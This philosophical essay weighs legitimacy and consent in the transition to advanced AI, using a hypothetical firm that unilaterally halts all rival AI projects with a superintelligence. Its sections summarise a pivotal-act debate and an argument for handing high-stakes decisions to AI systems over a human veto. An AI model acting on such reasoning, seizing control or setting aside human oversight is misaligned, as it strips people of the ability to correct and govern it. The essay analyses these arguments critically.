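# Legitimacy and Consent in the Transition to Advanced AI

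## What legitimacy and consent mean for the AI transition

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems come to match and then surpass people at most kinds of thinking. Much of the writing about it concerns safety, above all alignment, the problem of building systems that reliably do what the people in control of them intend. Legitimacy concerns whether those who decide how the transition goes have the right to decide it, and consent concerns whether the people who must live with the decision agreed to it. Both could remain in doubt even if the engineering succeeded completely.

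Suppose that a company, or a small coalition of companies and officials, is the first to build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. The system is well aligned, and its owners mean well. Without asking anyone, they use it to stop every rival project in the world. It finds the data centres, disables the training runs, and does so again whenever somebody starts a new one. Nobody is hurt, no government falls, and ordinary life goes on, perhaps better than before.

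Much about what the company did seems right. If ten projects were racing, and any of them might have produced a system beyond human control, the company has removed a danger to everyone alive, including people who would have objected. A bystander doesn't take a vote before pulling a child out of the road, and asking first might have taken years and led the rivals to speed up.

Unlike the bystander, who goes home afterward, the company stays in place. It has shut down lawful work, so "harms nobody" holds only if losing a research project does not count as a harm. It can also shut down whatever else it comes to dislike, and nobody can dismiss it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) applies to an AI governor a test from republican political theory, under which a ruler who could interfere at will dominates people even if he never does so. The company would fail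 that test too, however kind its owners are.

### Two questions about the case

Whether a safe outcome without consent counts as success is a moral question. How long it would last is a factual question that depends on how people and governments behave, and someone with no moral view of the company could study it. The outcome that has to last is a settlement, meaning the lasting arrangement of who controls advanced AI, under what rules and for whose benefit. The company's settlement is an imposed settlement, because most of the people who must live under it never agreed to it. Its durability is how long it holds without collapse, revolt or widespread evasion.

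Judging a settlement by consent can give a different answer from judging it by outcomes. If the company's system detects rivals so well that none gets anywhere for two centuries, the settlement is durable, but a person who puts consent first will still call it a usurpation, perhaps a worse one for having lasted. If instead a dozen governments resent the company enough to rebuild in secret within five years, someone who judges by outcomes must admit that the settlement failed, even if they approved of the company's aim. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a settlement will last either, since states sign treaties and later leave them.

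There is nonetheless some reason to expect a link. In *Legitimacy Intermediation in the Multilevel European Polity and Its Collapse*, the political scientist Scharpf (2012) notes that governments demand things their subjects would rather not give. They can secure compliance by threats, by rewards, or because people believe that they ought to comply. A government that relies mainly on threats and rewards will, he argues, be "oppressive, ineffective and wasteful". Belief matters most when a rule demands a large sacrifice and people could evade it at little risk. By that reasoning, the company has a strong need for such belief, because it has made powerful states and firms give up what may be the most valuable technology they ever worked on. Scharpf was writing about the European Union, though, and his argument depends on the resources needed to watch and punish people, which a superintelligence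 might greatly reduce.

### Legitimacy and authority

Normative legitimacy is the moral right to make binding decisions for others. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker or a decision has that right. A conman in a convincing uniform who collects fines on a train has perceived legitimacy but no right to collect them, while a real inspector who has left her badge at home has the right even if passengers don't believe her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) credits the sociologist Max Weber with an influential account of perceived legitimacy. Weber thought that faith in a social order produces steadier behaviour than self-interest or habit. The moral question about the company concerns its normative legitimacy, while the factual question depends largely on its perceived legitimacy. The company could use its system to persuade the world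 that it had acted rightly, which would help the settlement last without improving the company's moral standing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes authority, the right to rule by issuing commands and perhaps enforcing them, from power, the mere ability to get one's way. A teacher who sets homework has authority because her say-so gives the pupils a reason to do it, while a bully who takes their lunch money has only power. Knowing best does not turn power into authority. Rost uses the philosopher David Estlund's phrase "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring a right to command from superior knowledge. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that does not give her the right to order him to eat it.

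Legitimacy also differs from justice, though philosophers dispute by how much. John Rawls, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, held that just institutions are necessarily legitimate, while Philip Pettit holds that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just order in the wrong way. John Simmons argues that the advantages of a state over no state may justify having one, but that a particular state gains a right to obedience only from its citizens' actual consent. By the same reasoning, in the running case, it may be good that somebody stopped the race, but the company did not acquire a right to rule by doing so.

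### Consent

Actual consent is agreement that the people affected have really given, as when a patient signs the form before an operation. Tacit consent is agreement that people show by their conduct. A diner who orders a meal has agreed to pay for it, even if she never says so. Hypothetical consent is agreement that people would give under stated conditions. Surgeons operate on an unconscious crash victim because he would surely say yes if he could speak.

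Nobody has obtained the public's actual consent to build superintelligence, and *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) criticizes the companies for this. A defender of the companies might argue that the public has consented tacitly. *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Townhall, 2026), an opinion piece against putting innovation to a vote, comes close to this argument. It describes the free market as a form of democracy in which customers tell entrepreneurs whether their ideas are popular, so the public already steers AI. This argument has some merit, since nobody voted on the tractor and a society that voted on every invention might well stop inventing.

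But a customer who pays for a chatbot has agreed only to a chatbot, and people who aren't customers haven't agreed even to that. The diner's silence counts as agreement partly because she could have left the restaurant, and nobody can leave the company's settlement. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a similar objection to consultations that companies run themselves. The frontier developer Anthropic (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) worked with a non-profit organisation to bring together around 1,000 Americans to revise the written principles for its Claude models. The participants could suggest changes to the system but had no say in whether it should exist.

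That leaves the company with hypothetical consent, probably its best defence, which holds that well-informed people would have agreed if they had understood the danger. That may be true, but the conclusion depends mostly on the conditions, and the company chooses them. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that a public has no collective will apart from some procedure for representing it. Even a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample studies and debates a question before answering, shows what the public would think if it were better informed, which may differ from what it does think. For this reason, they warn against letting AI-made summaries of opinion settle binding decisions. Even if a superintelligence predicted humanity's answer far more accurately than a poll could, the result would still be a prediction. Besides, the crash victim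 is unconscious and can't be asked, while the company could have asked humanity.

### Mandates, participation, procedure and results

Modern states rarely put a question to every citizen. They rely on a democratic mandate, which is authority that can be traced to a vote or to a body answerable to voters. Nobody elects the governors of a central bank, who can raise mortgage costs across the country, but an elected legislature typically gave them that power and can take it back. Rost argues that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the delegate and revoke its authority, and doubts that they could still do so if the delegate were a superintelligence.

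The mandate gap is the difference between the importance of a decision about frontier AI and the democratic authority behind it. The gap varies in size. A company needs no mandate to set the price of its chatbot, but the company in the running case has closed down a field of research for the whole world without one.

Scharpf sorts the arguments for a government's legitimacy into two kinds. Input legitimacy comes from participation. When the owners of flats in a building vote to install a lift, those who voted against it pay their share because they had a say. Output legitimacy comes from results. Most people don't know who runs their waterworks, but they accept its management as long as the water is clean. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt, 2010) adds throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the procedures between participation and results,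 judged by their efficiency, accountability, transparency and openness to consultation. A student who fails an exam had no vote on her mark, but she may accept it if the examiners published their criteria, marked without seeing names and heard her appeal.

By these measures the company has only results to show. The debate over the European Union gives some support both to those who think results can make up for the rest and to those who don't. Scharpf, as Schmidt reports him, thought that legitimacy needs participation as well as results, yet concluded that the Union had to rely on results because Europeans lacked the collective identity that participation requires. Humanity has even less of one, so a defender of the company can say that legitimacy through participation was never possible at the scale of the world. Legitimacy through procedure was possible, however, because the company could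 have published its plans, let inspectors in and given its rivals a hearing. Without any of that, the public has only the company's word for the results, at least for those that do not show in daily life.

### Why the question became pressing

By late 2026 AI systems were doing part of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own products, and they vary by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. People remained central throughout. Anthropic's models were also producing results outside AI research. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes quantum circuits that Claude Mythos 5 designed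 with no human input between rounds, some of them better than published designs by a factor of ten or more. It also describes a new algorithm, developed with the help of unreleased Claude models, that bears on a type of encryption underlying two major standards. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude claimed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* called the claim unverified, while *AI #196*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, treats it as proved and reports that Anthropic has cut the machine-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. None of this amounts to the superintelligence of the running case, but it does suggest that there may be little time left to ask anyone for consent.

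Very few people decide whether to speed up or slow down the development of these systems. OpenAI paused the training of most of its capable models in September, and on 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks. Each company made the decision itself. An accord that President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed on 29 September leaves audits to the companies' own boards and, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and somebody solves alignment. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company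 make up about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are gut estimates with wide ranges, partly run through a simple model. Still, they apply to the running case, and they suggest that control by the coalition that includes a head of government is likelier than control by the company alone.

### The settlements under discussion

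A ban or pause would stop the most advanced development, either permanently or until safeguards catch up. Common Dreams quotes Yassamin Ansari, a member of the US Congress, calling for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Licensed private development would leave the work with companies under public rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a federal law of this kind, with mandatory tests and, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), a regulator able to block a release. In a joint international project, several states would build or control the most capable systems together. If one state got far enough ahead, its government and companies could dictate terms to everyone else. Handing decisions to AI would give the systems a share of authority. Rost tested a limited version of this against six requirements,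 including accountability and the possibility of shutdown, and found structural failures on four.

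## Arguments on whether a good outcome excuses the lack of consent

In the running case, a company stops every rival AI project in the world without asking or hurting anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes judging a method of political decision by its consequences, compared with those of other methods, from judging it by inherent qualities such as fairness. Anyone who judges only by consequences can excuse the company completely. Philosophers who require more than good consequences disagree about whether the company lacks people's agreement, a justification that everyone could accept, or equal standing between its owners and everyone else.

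### Authority that comes from good results

Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, defends a "service conception", on which authorities exist to serve the people they direct. It rests on the normal justification thesis. Roughly, Ann has authority over Ben if he would act more in line with the reasons he already has by following her directives than by following his own judgment. A patient taking five medicines has good reason to avoid dangerous combinations, and she will avoid more of them by following the pharmacist's instructions than by guessing. On this view, those instructions replace her own judgment and bind her even if she never agreed to follow them.

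Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. A computer might choose better spouses than people do, but people should still choose their own.

Raz's thesis gives the company a good claim to authority. The company's rivals already have strong reason not to endanger everyone alive, and if they can't judge the danger as well as the company can, they act better on that reason by obeying the company. But on Raz's account, the company has authority only where obeying it helps others act on reasons they already have. A rival whose project really is safe would gain nothing by obeying, so the company has no authority over it, and being right about training runs gives the company no authority over schools or taxes. Coke (2018), in a master's thesis that compares Raz with theories of consent, worries that this may justify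 selective obedience. That is a serious weakness in a worldwide ban, since every laboratory will think its own project is safe.

The independence condition raises a further doubt. A ban on dangerous experiments is like the pharmacist's instruction, because few people care about deciding such things for themselves. How people will live alongside superintelligence, who will own it and what work will remain for humans are more like the choice of a spouse. So the company has a good case for the ban but a weaker one for settling these other questions. Rost adds that Raz's test works only if people can judge an authority's record for themselves. A superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would otherwise have gone, and it could influence the measures by which people judge it.

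Some philosophers reject the test itself. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz can't explain why democratic decisions might bind people apart from their usefulness. If a town votes for a worse bus route than the one its engineer recommended, many people think the vote still settles the matter. People who don't share that reaction will find the objection weak.

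In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, Arneson (2019) calls a political regime a tool, which people should judge entirely by the consequences of setting it up and keeping it, compared with the available alternatives. Philosophers call this view instrumentalism. An instrumentalist can favour democracy almost everywhere because democracies tend to do better. But if every regime that Canada could adopt would turn out badly, and a dictatorship slightly less badly than the rest, the instrumentalist would choose the dictatorship.

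In Arneson's main example, five strangers are in danger high on a steep mountain and must rope themselves together to get down. Three are experienced mountaineers, and the two novices demand an equal say in choosing the route. The mountaineers, who are stronger, refuse and take charge. Arneson sides with them, because he thinks nobody has a right to take part in a decision when doing so makes the decision worse and causes others serious, avoidable harm. He reaches the same verdict if the slope is gentler, so that a mistake means only broken bones or a night in the cold, and if the mountain is so tall that the descent lasts a lifetime. He would let the novices unrope and go their own way at their own risk, because the mountaineers overrule them to protect the others on the rope, not for the novices' own good.

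The company resembles the mountaineers in that it uses force, the stakes are high, and it restrains its rivals for the sake of third parties. But unlike the mountaineers, who have brought people down mountains before, the company has no relevant record, because nobody has brought a civilisation through the arrival of superintelligence. In the mountaineering case, three of the five people are experts, so a vote might well have produced the same result. A group of two mountaineers and three novices would be a much harder test of the right to a say. I suspect most people would still back the mountaineers on the steep slope, but fewer would on the lifelong descent, where the group has to settle how to live as well as which way to walk.

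Instrumentalism also supports the company's rule less than it might seem to, because the company must compare its rule with every alternative, not only the race. It could stop the race and then hand control of the system to another body. If that would be nearly as safe and carry less danger of abuse, an instrumentalist should tell the owners to give up control.

### Handing decisions to morally reflective AIs

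*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), which a pseudonymous blogger wrote while visiting the research organisation Forethought, takes this kind of reasoning much further. The essay argues that people should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their minds in response to argument. Such systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed, while humans have a long record of moral disasters that seemed normal at the time. The essay compares a human veto over a wiser system to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. People would first need strong evidence that the systems have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences, and have made good decisions where less was at stake, for instance in running a company.

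The essay contains several replies to the charge that a handover to AIs would disenfranchise humanity. One is that most future minds will probably be digital, and human rule might deny them any rights at all, which would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Another is a compromise in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. A third is that having a say may matter only because it leads to good decisions. For example, children can't vote, and nobody thinks uninformed people must have a say in which cancer treatments to develop. Finally, if a handover benefits billions of beings for each human who loses a vote, the author thinks the benefit outweighs the loss.

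The argument from numbers relies on the assumptions that digital minds would be conscious, that people or AIs would create them in enormous quantities, and that benefits to them can make up for losses to people who object. The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, since children grow up and get the vote. The author also describes electing representatives as a kind of handover, but voters can dismiss their representatives. This may be why the essay recommends a legal process that would let humans reverse an early handover.

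Accepting all the replies would still not excuse the company. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation, from domination. In the running case, humans still steer civilisation because the owners are human, and the complaint is that the owners dominate everyone else. Bentham's Bulldog treats a power grab by a company as a danger, and suggests an international project, or a rule that leading models from several companies must agree on a plan before anyone hands them power. The essay also describes people granting AIs political rights or making deals with one another, so the handover it recommends might involve a good deal of consent.

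### Consent and its rarity

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), held that people are naturally free and equal and that nobody can come under another's political power without consenting. Once people have joined a political community, its majority can bind them. Locke made the consent requirement easier to meet by allowing tacit consent, so that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, agrees to obey its laws while doing so.

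Locke also supplies an argument for the company. He thought that where there is no government, everyone may restrain and punish people who threaten others. No government rules the whole world, so the company can claim that it needed no permission to stop projects that endangered everybody. But he thought that people judge badly in their own cases, and this was one of his main reasons for wanting government. A company that decides which of its competitors are too dangerous to continue is judging in its own case. Besides, the right to restrain an attacker ends when the attack does, and it never becomes a right to govern him.

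David Hume, in "Of the Original Contract" (1748), argued that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. He also rejected the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its country, since a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't choose to leave. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea. He thought people should obey governments because society couldn't survive otherwise.

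A defender of the company can argue that if legitimacy required consent, hardly any government would be legitimate, so the company's lack of consent would not be a special objection to it. John Simmons accepts the premise. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) he argues that few citizens have done anything that counts as consent, and concludes that most people have no general duty to obey their state as such, though they often have other reasons to do what the law requires.

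But Hume's ship analogy also counts against the company's case. The peasant could at least imagine another country, while nobody can leave a worldwide settlement. And many states that began in conquest have since given their citizens ways to remove the people in charge. Hume's history is good evidence that a bad beginning doesn't condemn a government forever, but it gives much less support to a government that never gains a better claim to rule.

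### Reasons that everyone could accept

John Rawls's liberal principle of legitimacy, set out in *Political Liberalism* (1993), is easier to satisfy than a requirement that everyone agree. It holds that political power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Reasonable citizens are, roughly, people who are willing to live with others on fair terms even though they disagree about religion and the meaning of life. Because the principle doesn't require anyone to have actually consented, Hume's historical argument is not an objection to it.

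The company's claim that somebody should stop the race is easy to justify publicly, because people of nearly every outlook want to stay alive. Its claim that it should be the one to stop the race, and should go on deciding afterward, is harder to justify because it depends on the company's competence and good character, which a reasonable person could doubt without making any mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund distinguishes the expert from the boss. He grants that some people know better than others about politics, but objects that any proposed group of experts will face reasonable doubts, for example that their education or social class has biased them in ways nobody has noticed yet. It is easy to raise such doubts about the leaders of a single AI company.

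Estlund's argument from normative consent also helps the company. Suppose that after a plane crash a flight attendant orders an unhurt passenger to help the injured, and he refuses to accept her authority. Estlund thinks she has authority over him anyway, because it is wrong for him to refuse it. A defender of the company might say the same about the rival laboratories. But the passenger had only one attendant to obey, whereas a treaty body could also order the rivals to stop. They might therefore be wrong to refuse to stop, but not wrong to refuse to take that order from this company.

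Rost sees a further problem if the company lets its superintelligence make decisions. If no human could follow its reasoning even with full access, the decisions couldn't be justified to the public, because nobody could check whether the reasons were acceptable. Better tools may eventually let people inspect reasoning that they can't inspect now, but they wouldn't help with reasoning that is beyond human understanding. The problem matters little for the ban, which can be explained in a sentence, and more for the many smaller decisions that would follow it.

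Public justification requires somebody to decide who counts as reasonable, and the company will be tempted to leave out whoever objects. There may also be no arrangement that could stop the race and satisfy all reasonable people in time. Even then, the principle would not clearly favour doing nothing, because nobody has justified the race to the public either.

### A kind master is still a master

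The company fails Philip Pettit's republican test, under which power dominates people even when it is not used. Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test", under which people should be able to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Thomas Christiano makes a related demand, that institutions treat people as equals in a way those people can see. If the company weighed everyone's interests with perfect fairness but in secret, it would fail Christiano's demand, since only the owners would know.

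Arneson replies to Pettit with the example of a troll who lives under a bridge. The troll could stop people from crossing, but he is firmly disposed never to do so, and everyone knows it. By Pettit's definition, the troll dominates the people who cross. Yet they can look him in the eye, and if they bowed to him he might feel insulted. The example does seem to show that the mere ability to interfere can be harmless, but it doesn't fit the company well. Arneson can stipulate that the troll will never change and that everyone knows this, whereas owners of companies die, sell their shares and come under pressure from governments, and the public can't see into their minds.

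Arneson has a better argument, which concerns the total amount of domination. A regime that dominates its subjects mildly might be the only one able to stop them from dominating each other brutally. Ten projects that expose the whole world to disaster have a great deal of power over everyone, and the company ends that power. But the argument assumes, as Arneson says, that mild domination brings no other evils with it. That assumption is hard to believe when the dominating power has no rivals and nobody can dismiss it.

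Niko Kolodny, as Arneson summarises him, objects to relations in which some people have more power or authority than others, or receive more consideration because of who they are. Where a society can't avoid such relations, giving everyone equal influence over their terms makes them less bad. The company's settlement fails this test because its owners have all the influence over advanced AI. An AI that took orders from nobody might do better. Arneson points out that Kolodny requires equal influence, not any particular amount of it, so a random process that no citizen could control would not violate equality. Kolodny is concerned with relations among people, so anyone who objects to rule by an AI that takes orders from nobody would need a further argument. The political theorist Destri objects more generally that equality in people's relations can't account for the idea that democracy is necessary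 for legitimacy.

Voting doesn't guarantee equality either. Arneson gives the example of Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, which he pictures as having a stable Protestant majority that passes laws to subordinate Catholics, even though Catholics can still vote and speak freely. An AI settlement that most of the world had voted for could treat a minority the same way.

### The dispute over pivotal acts

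AI researchers have debated a case much like the running one under the name "pivotal act", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that once one team can build such a system, others will soon be able to as well. Careful teams therefore achieve little by holding back, because a careless one will eventually go ahead. He concluded that the first team with an AI it can direct safely must use it to remove the danger. He doubted that governments would act competently or in time.

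Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had already argued against planning for such an act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A laboratory that intends to shut down the others by force gives them reason to distrust it, hide their work and hurry, and gives governments reason to treat it as a threat. Critch agreed that the world needs some way to prevent dangerous AI, but he thought a laboratory with a powerful system could instead use it to give outside institutions the evidence and tools to regulate.

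Much of this disagreement is about consequences, so a person who doesn't care about consent could still side with Critch. If he is right, the company's plan to impose a solution raises the danger before the company acts, so it can't treat the danger as fixed when asking whether it may impose one. Yudkowsky's practical proposals have also changed, and since 2023 he has called for governments to agree to halt advanced AI development worldwide and to enforce that agreement.

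### The same choice with numbers

Suppose the imposed path, where the company stops everyone, has a 4% chance of a catastrophe that kills all of humanity. On the inclusive path, governments negotiate a joint halt while a few projects continue, and the chance is 6%. With about eight billion people alive, the inclusive path has 160 million more expected deaths.

An instrumentalist who counted only deaths would choose the imposed path, but most would also count how good life is afterward. Suppose a safe future is worth 1 if people have agreed to it and 1 − *d* if it is imposed on them, and catastrophe is worth 0. The imposed path is better only if 0.96 × (1 − *d*) is greater than 0.94, which means *d* must be below about 2%. Someone who thinks that living under an unaccountable company makes the future even 3% worse should therefore choose the inclusive path, even if they don't believe people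 have a right to a say.

Bentham's Bulldog roughly guesses that a future guided by a compromise among reasonable moral views is worth more than ten times as much as an unguided one. Suppose that, if catastrophe is avoided, the imposed path has a 20% chance of leading to the compromise, and that an unguided future is worth a tenth as much as a guided one. The inclusive path then needs only a 20.7% chance to be the better choice. Negotiation among many parties could plausibly raise the chance of a compromise by that much, so a person who cares about the very long future might have the stronger reason to ask for everyone's agreement.

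Raz's thesis slightly favours the company, whose path carries a 4% risk against 6% for the inclusive path. But the independence condition may cancel that advantage, because two more points of risk might be acceptable for the sake of deciding something so important oneself. A follower of Rawls or Estlund could say something similar. A patient can reasonably prefer a surgeon with a 6% death rate to one with a 4% rate because the first explains what he is doing, although she risks only her own life. Pettit, Kolodny and Christiano all give strong reasons for the inclusive path. Simmons supports it less than one might expect, because negotiating governments don't have everyone's actual consent either, and people who reject the outcome still bear the 6% risk. Whether anyone may expose others to such a risk is a separate question.

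If the imposed path instead carries a 1% chance of catastrophe and the inclusive path 30%, the difference is about 2.3 billion expected deaths. In the instrumentalist's formula, *d* can now be as high as about 29%, and on Bentham's Bulldog's figures the inclusive path would need a chance of compromise near 33% instead of 20.7%. It is hard to see how a reasonable person could insist on the inclusive path, and Estlund's normative consent becomes more plausible, since refusing to stop would be a grave wrong. Pettit's theory doesn't forbid imposing the safer path either. Arneson notes that Pettit allows a moral difference between mere domination and domination that involves actual interference, and human extinction would end everyone's freedom. A consent theorist can appeal to Locke's right to restrain an attacker.

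With a gap that wide, most of these views can accept that the company stops the race, but they disagree about whether it may stay in charge. The figures justify its control for as long as giving it up would bring the danger back, which may no longer be true ten years later. Only a pure instrumentalist would let the company keep control just because things were going well.

In practice the company would have to estimate these figures itself, with its own interests at stake, and no forecasting method could reliably tell 4% from 6%. A gap between 1% and 30% would be easier for others to see. But if they can see it, the company may be able to persuade governments to act, and then it has less need to act alone. The case for imposing a settlement is strongest when the danger is large and others either can't see it or won't respond. Such situations do occur, but someone who is wrong about the danger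 would describe their situation the same way.

### Does an imposed settlement count as success?

Whether the company was right to act is a separate question from whether the transition succeeded. A surgeon can be right to amputate a leg even though the patient loses it.

People who put consent or non-domination first may answer that the transition failed. They then have to answer Hume, because by the same standard hardly any country has been founded successfully. They must also explain why a world where everyone is alive and prosperous belongs in the same category as a catastrophe. Their natural reply is that the company avoided the catastrophe but left the transition unfinished. That is sensible, but it comes close to admitting a partial success.

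Others will say that it succeeded, but that the success is diminished. They need to say by how much, since a loss of 1% and a loss of 30% lead to opposite choices in the example above, and whether the loss happens once or continues. If the wrong was the act of imposing the settlement, it might come to look small over centuries of good life. If the wrong is that people live under rulers whom nobody can dismiss, it recurs every year, and the total grows the longer the settlement lasts. Pettit's reasoning supports the view that the loss continues, and I think he is right, because the owners' power over everyone else doesn't shrink as the memory of the takeover fades.

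A third answer is that the settlement succeeds if people later ratify it and are free to refuse. In law, if an agent signs a contract without authority, the person he claimed to act for can approve it afterward, and the contract then counts as though she had authorised it from the start. But her approval matters because she could have rejected the contract, whereas a vote held years after the company acted couldn't undo what it had done. So a free vote could give the company's successor a right to govern from then on, but it is more doubtful whether it could make the original act consensual, especially for people who had died in the meantime.

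How free the vote is depends on what happens if people refuse. If a refusal would restart the race, voters are much like the passenger on Hume's ship, who can leave only by jumping into the sea, and their approval mostly shows that they want to avoid the race. A better ballot would separate the ban from the company, so that people could keep the ban and choose someone else to enforce it. It also matters what happens without a vote, because a company whose control continues by default can put the vote off forever, while one whose control expires on a date it can't change has to win people's agreement.

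The harder problem is that the settlement may shape what people think of it. Bales mentions that AI systems might steer civilisation by influencing human preferences and beliefs. A company with a superintelligence could do this on purpose, or it could happen unintentionally if the system answers most people's questions and teaches their children. Bernard Williams argues in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005) that people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count in favour of a power if that power produced the acceptance.

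The test would condemn every state that runs schools if it were applied strictly, so it has to be a matter of degree. Voters under an ordinary government can usually hear from opposition parties, foreign newspapers and people who remember an earlier regime. Under a worldwide settlement there would be no foreign newspapers, and after two or three generations nobody would remember an earlier regime. An early vote would therefore be more trustworthy than a late one, but people might not yet know how the settlement worked, which is a reason to hold more than one vote. The company would also have to keep its system out of the campaign and let outsiders who understood the system well enough check that it had done so.

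## Arguments on exposing everyone to a risk they did not accept

A vote held after superintelligence arrives comes too late for people to accept or reject the risk of building it, because by then the developers' gamble has either succeeded or killed everyone. Some critics of the AI companies think that building superintelligence would wrong the people it endangered even if it went well, just as a drunk driver wrongs the people he drives past even if he hits no one.

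### Who makes the argument

Rost reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an "impermissible imposition", and cites two works. Neither makes consent its main argument. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues chiefly that superhuman general-purpose AI would escape human control and, even if it did not, would concentrate power in a few companies. He raises consent when he allows that people may one day choose to build more independent systems, a decision he reserves for "humanity as a whole". Rost's bibliography gives the essay a subtitle that calls superintelligence without consent theft, but the essay's own subtitle is about closing the gates to superintelligence. The other work is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything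 like current methods would lead to human extinction. If they are right, consent hardly matters, because almost nobody would agree to certain death.

Consent matters more when the odds are open to debate. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* quotes Tristan Harris, a campaigner on the harms of technology, who claims that the heads of the leading laboratories privately expect an 80% chance of utopia and a 20% chance that everyone dies, and are willing to take the bet. He objects that they never asked the other eight billion people. Torres compares the laboratories to a fertiliser company in Toronto whose head announces that a new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would stop him without first asking how good the fertiliser was.

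Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 that treats safety and consent as separate conditions. The statement, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". On that view, a laboratory that had convinced every scientist its work was safe would still need strong public support before proceeding.

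### Informed consent as a model

Doctors who experiment on people work under the strictest rule of this kind. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, requires that subjects consent voluntarily, know the hazards and be free to leave. By that standard, building superintelligence is an experiment on eight billion people, few of whom know how much risk the developers expect and none of whom can leave.

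The Code also forbids experiments that researchers have reason to expect will kill or disable subjects, with a possible exception where the researchers are subjects themselves. AI developers are subjects too, since they would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. Their exposure is some evidence that they sincerely think the gamble is worthwhile, but it doesn't give them permission to impose it on others, just as a driver willing to speed on an icy road still needs his passengers' consent.

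The medical rule that each person must consent to a risk doesn't work when the risk can't be limited to those who accept it. A drug trial enrols only people who agree, so anyone who refuses decides only what happens to her own body. A risk of extinction falls on everyone or on nobody, so one person's refusal would decide the matter for everyone. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, no country could have licensed a nuclear power station or let aircraft fly over towns.

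Emergency research is a closer comparison. Since 1996, American regulations have let researchers test treatments on patients who are in mortal danger and can't consent in time, provided that existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. The researchers must consult the community from which the patients will come, publish the plan and its risks beforehand, and have an independent committee monitor the data. The case for skipping consent is weaker for AI, because the public is not incapacitated. But an AI developer could meet all three requirements without getting everyone's consent, and it is fairer to criticize a developer for failing to meet them than for lacking that consent.

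### Justifying a risk to each person

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a moral test that doesn't depend on actual consent. An act is wrong if any principle allowing it could reasonably be rejected by someone. This is a form of contractualism, which grounds morality in what people could justify to one another. Scanlon compares people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In his example, a technician is trapped under equipment in a television station, suffering painful shocks, and rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon concludes that they must free him, because no single viewer's complaint about missing the match is nearly as strong as his.

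The test becomes ambiguous when nobody yet knows who will suffer. Suppose a vaccine spares every child a month of painful illness but kills one child in a million. Before the vaccinations begin, the programme is easy to justify to every parent, since each child has excellent odds. Afterward, in a country with fifty million children, about fifty have died so that the others could avoid a month of illness, and the programme is much harder to justify to those fifty. Scanlon favoured the later standpoint in the book and has since moved towards the earlier one. The later standpoint seems to forbid much of ordinary life, including road traffic.

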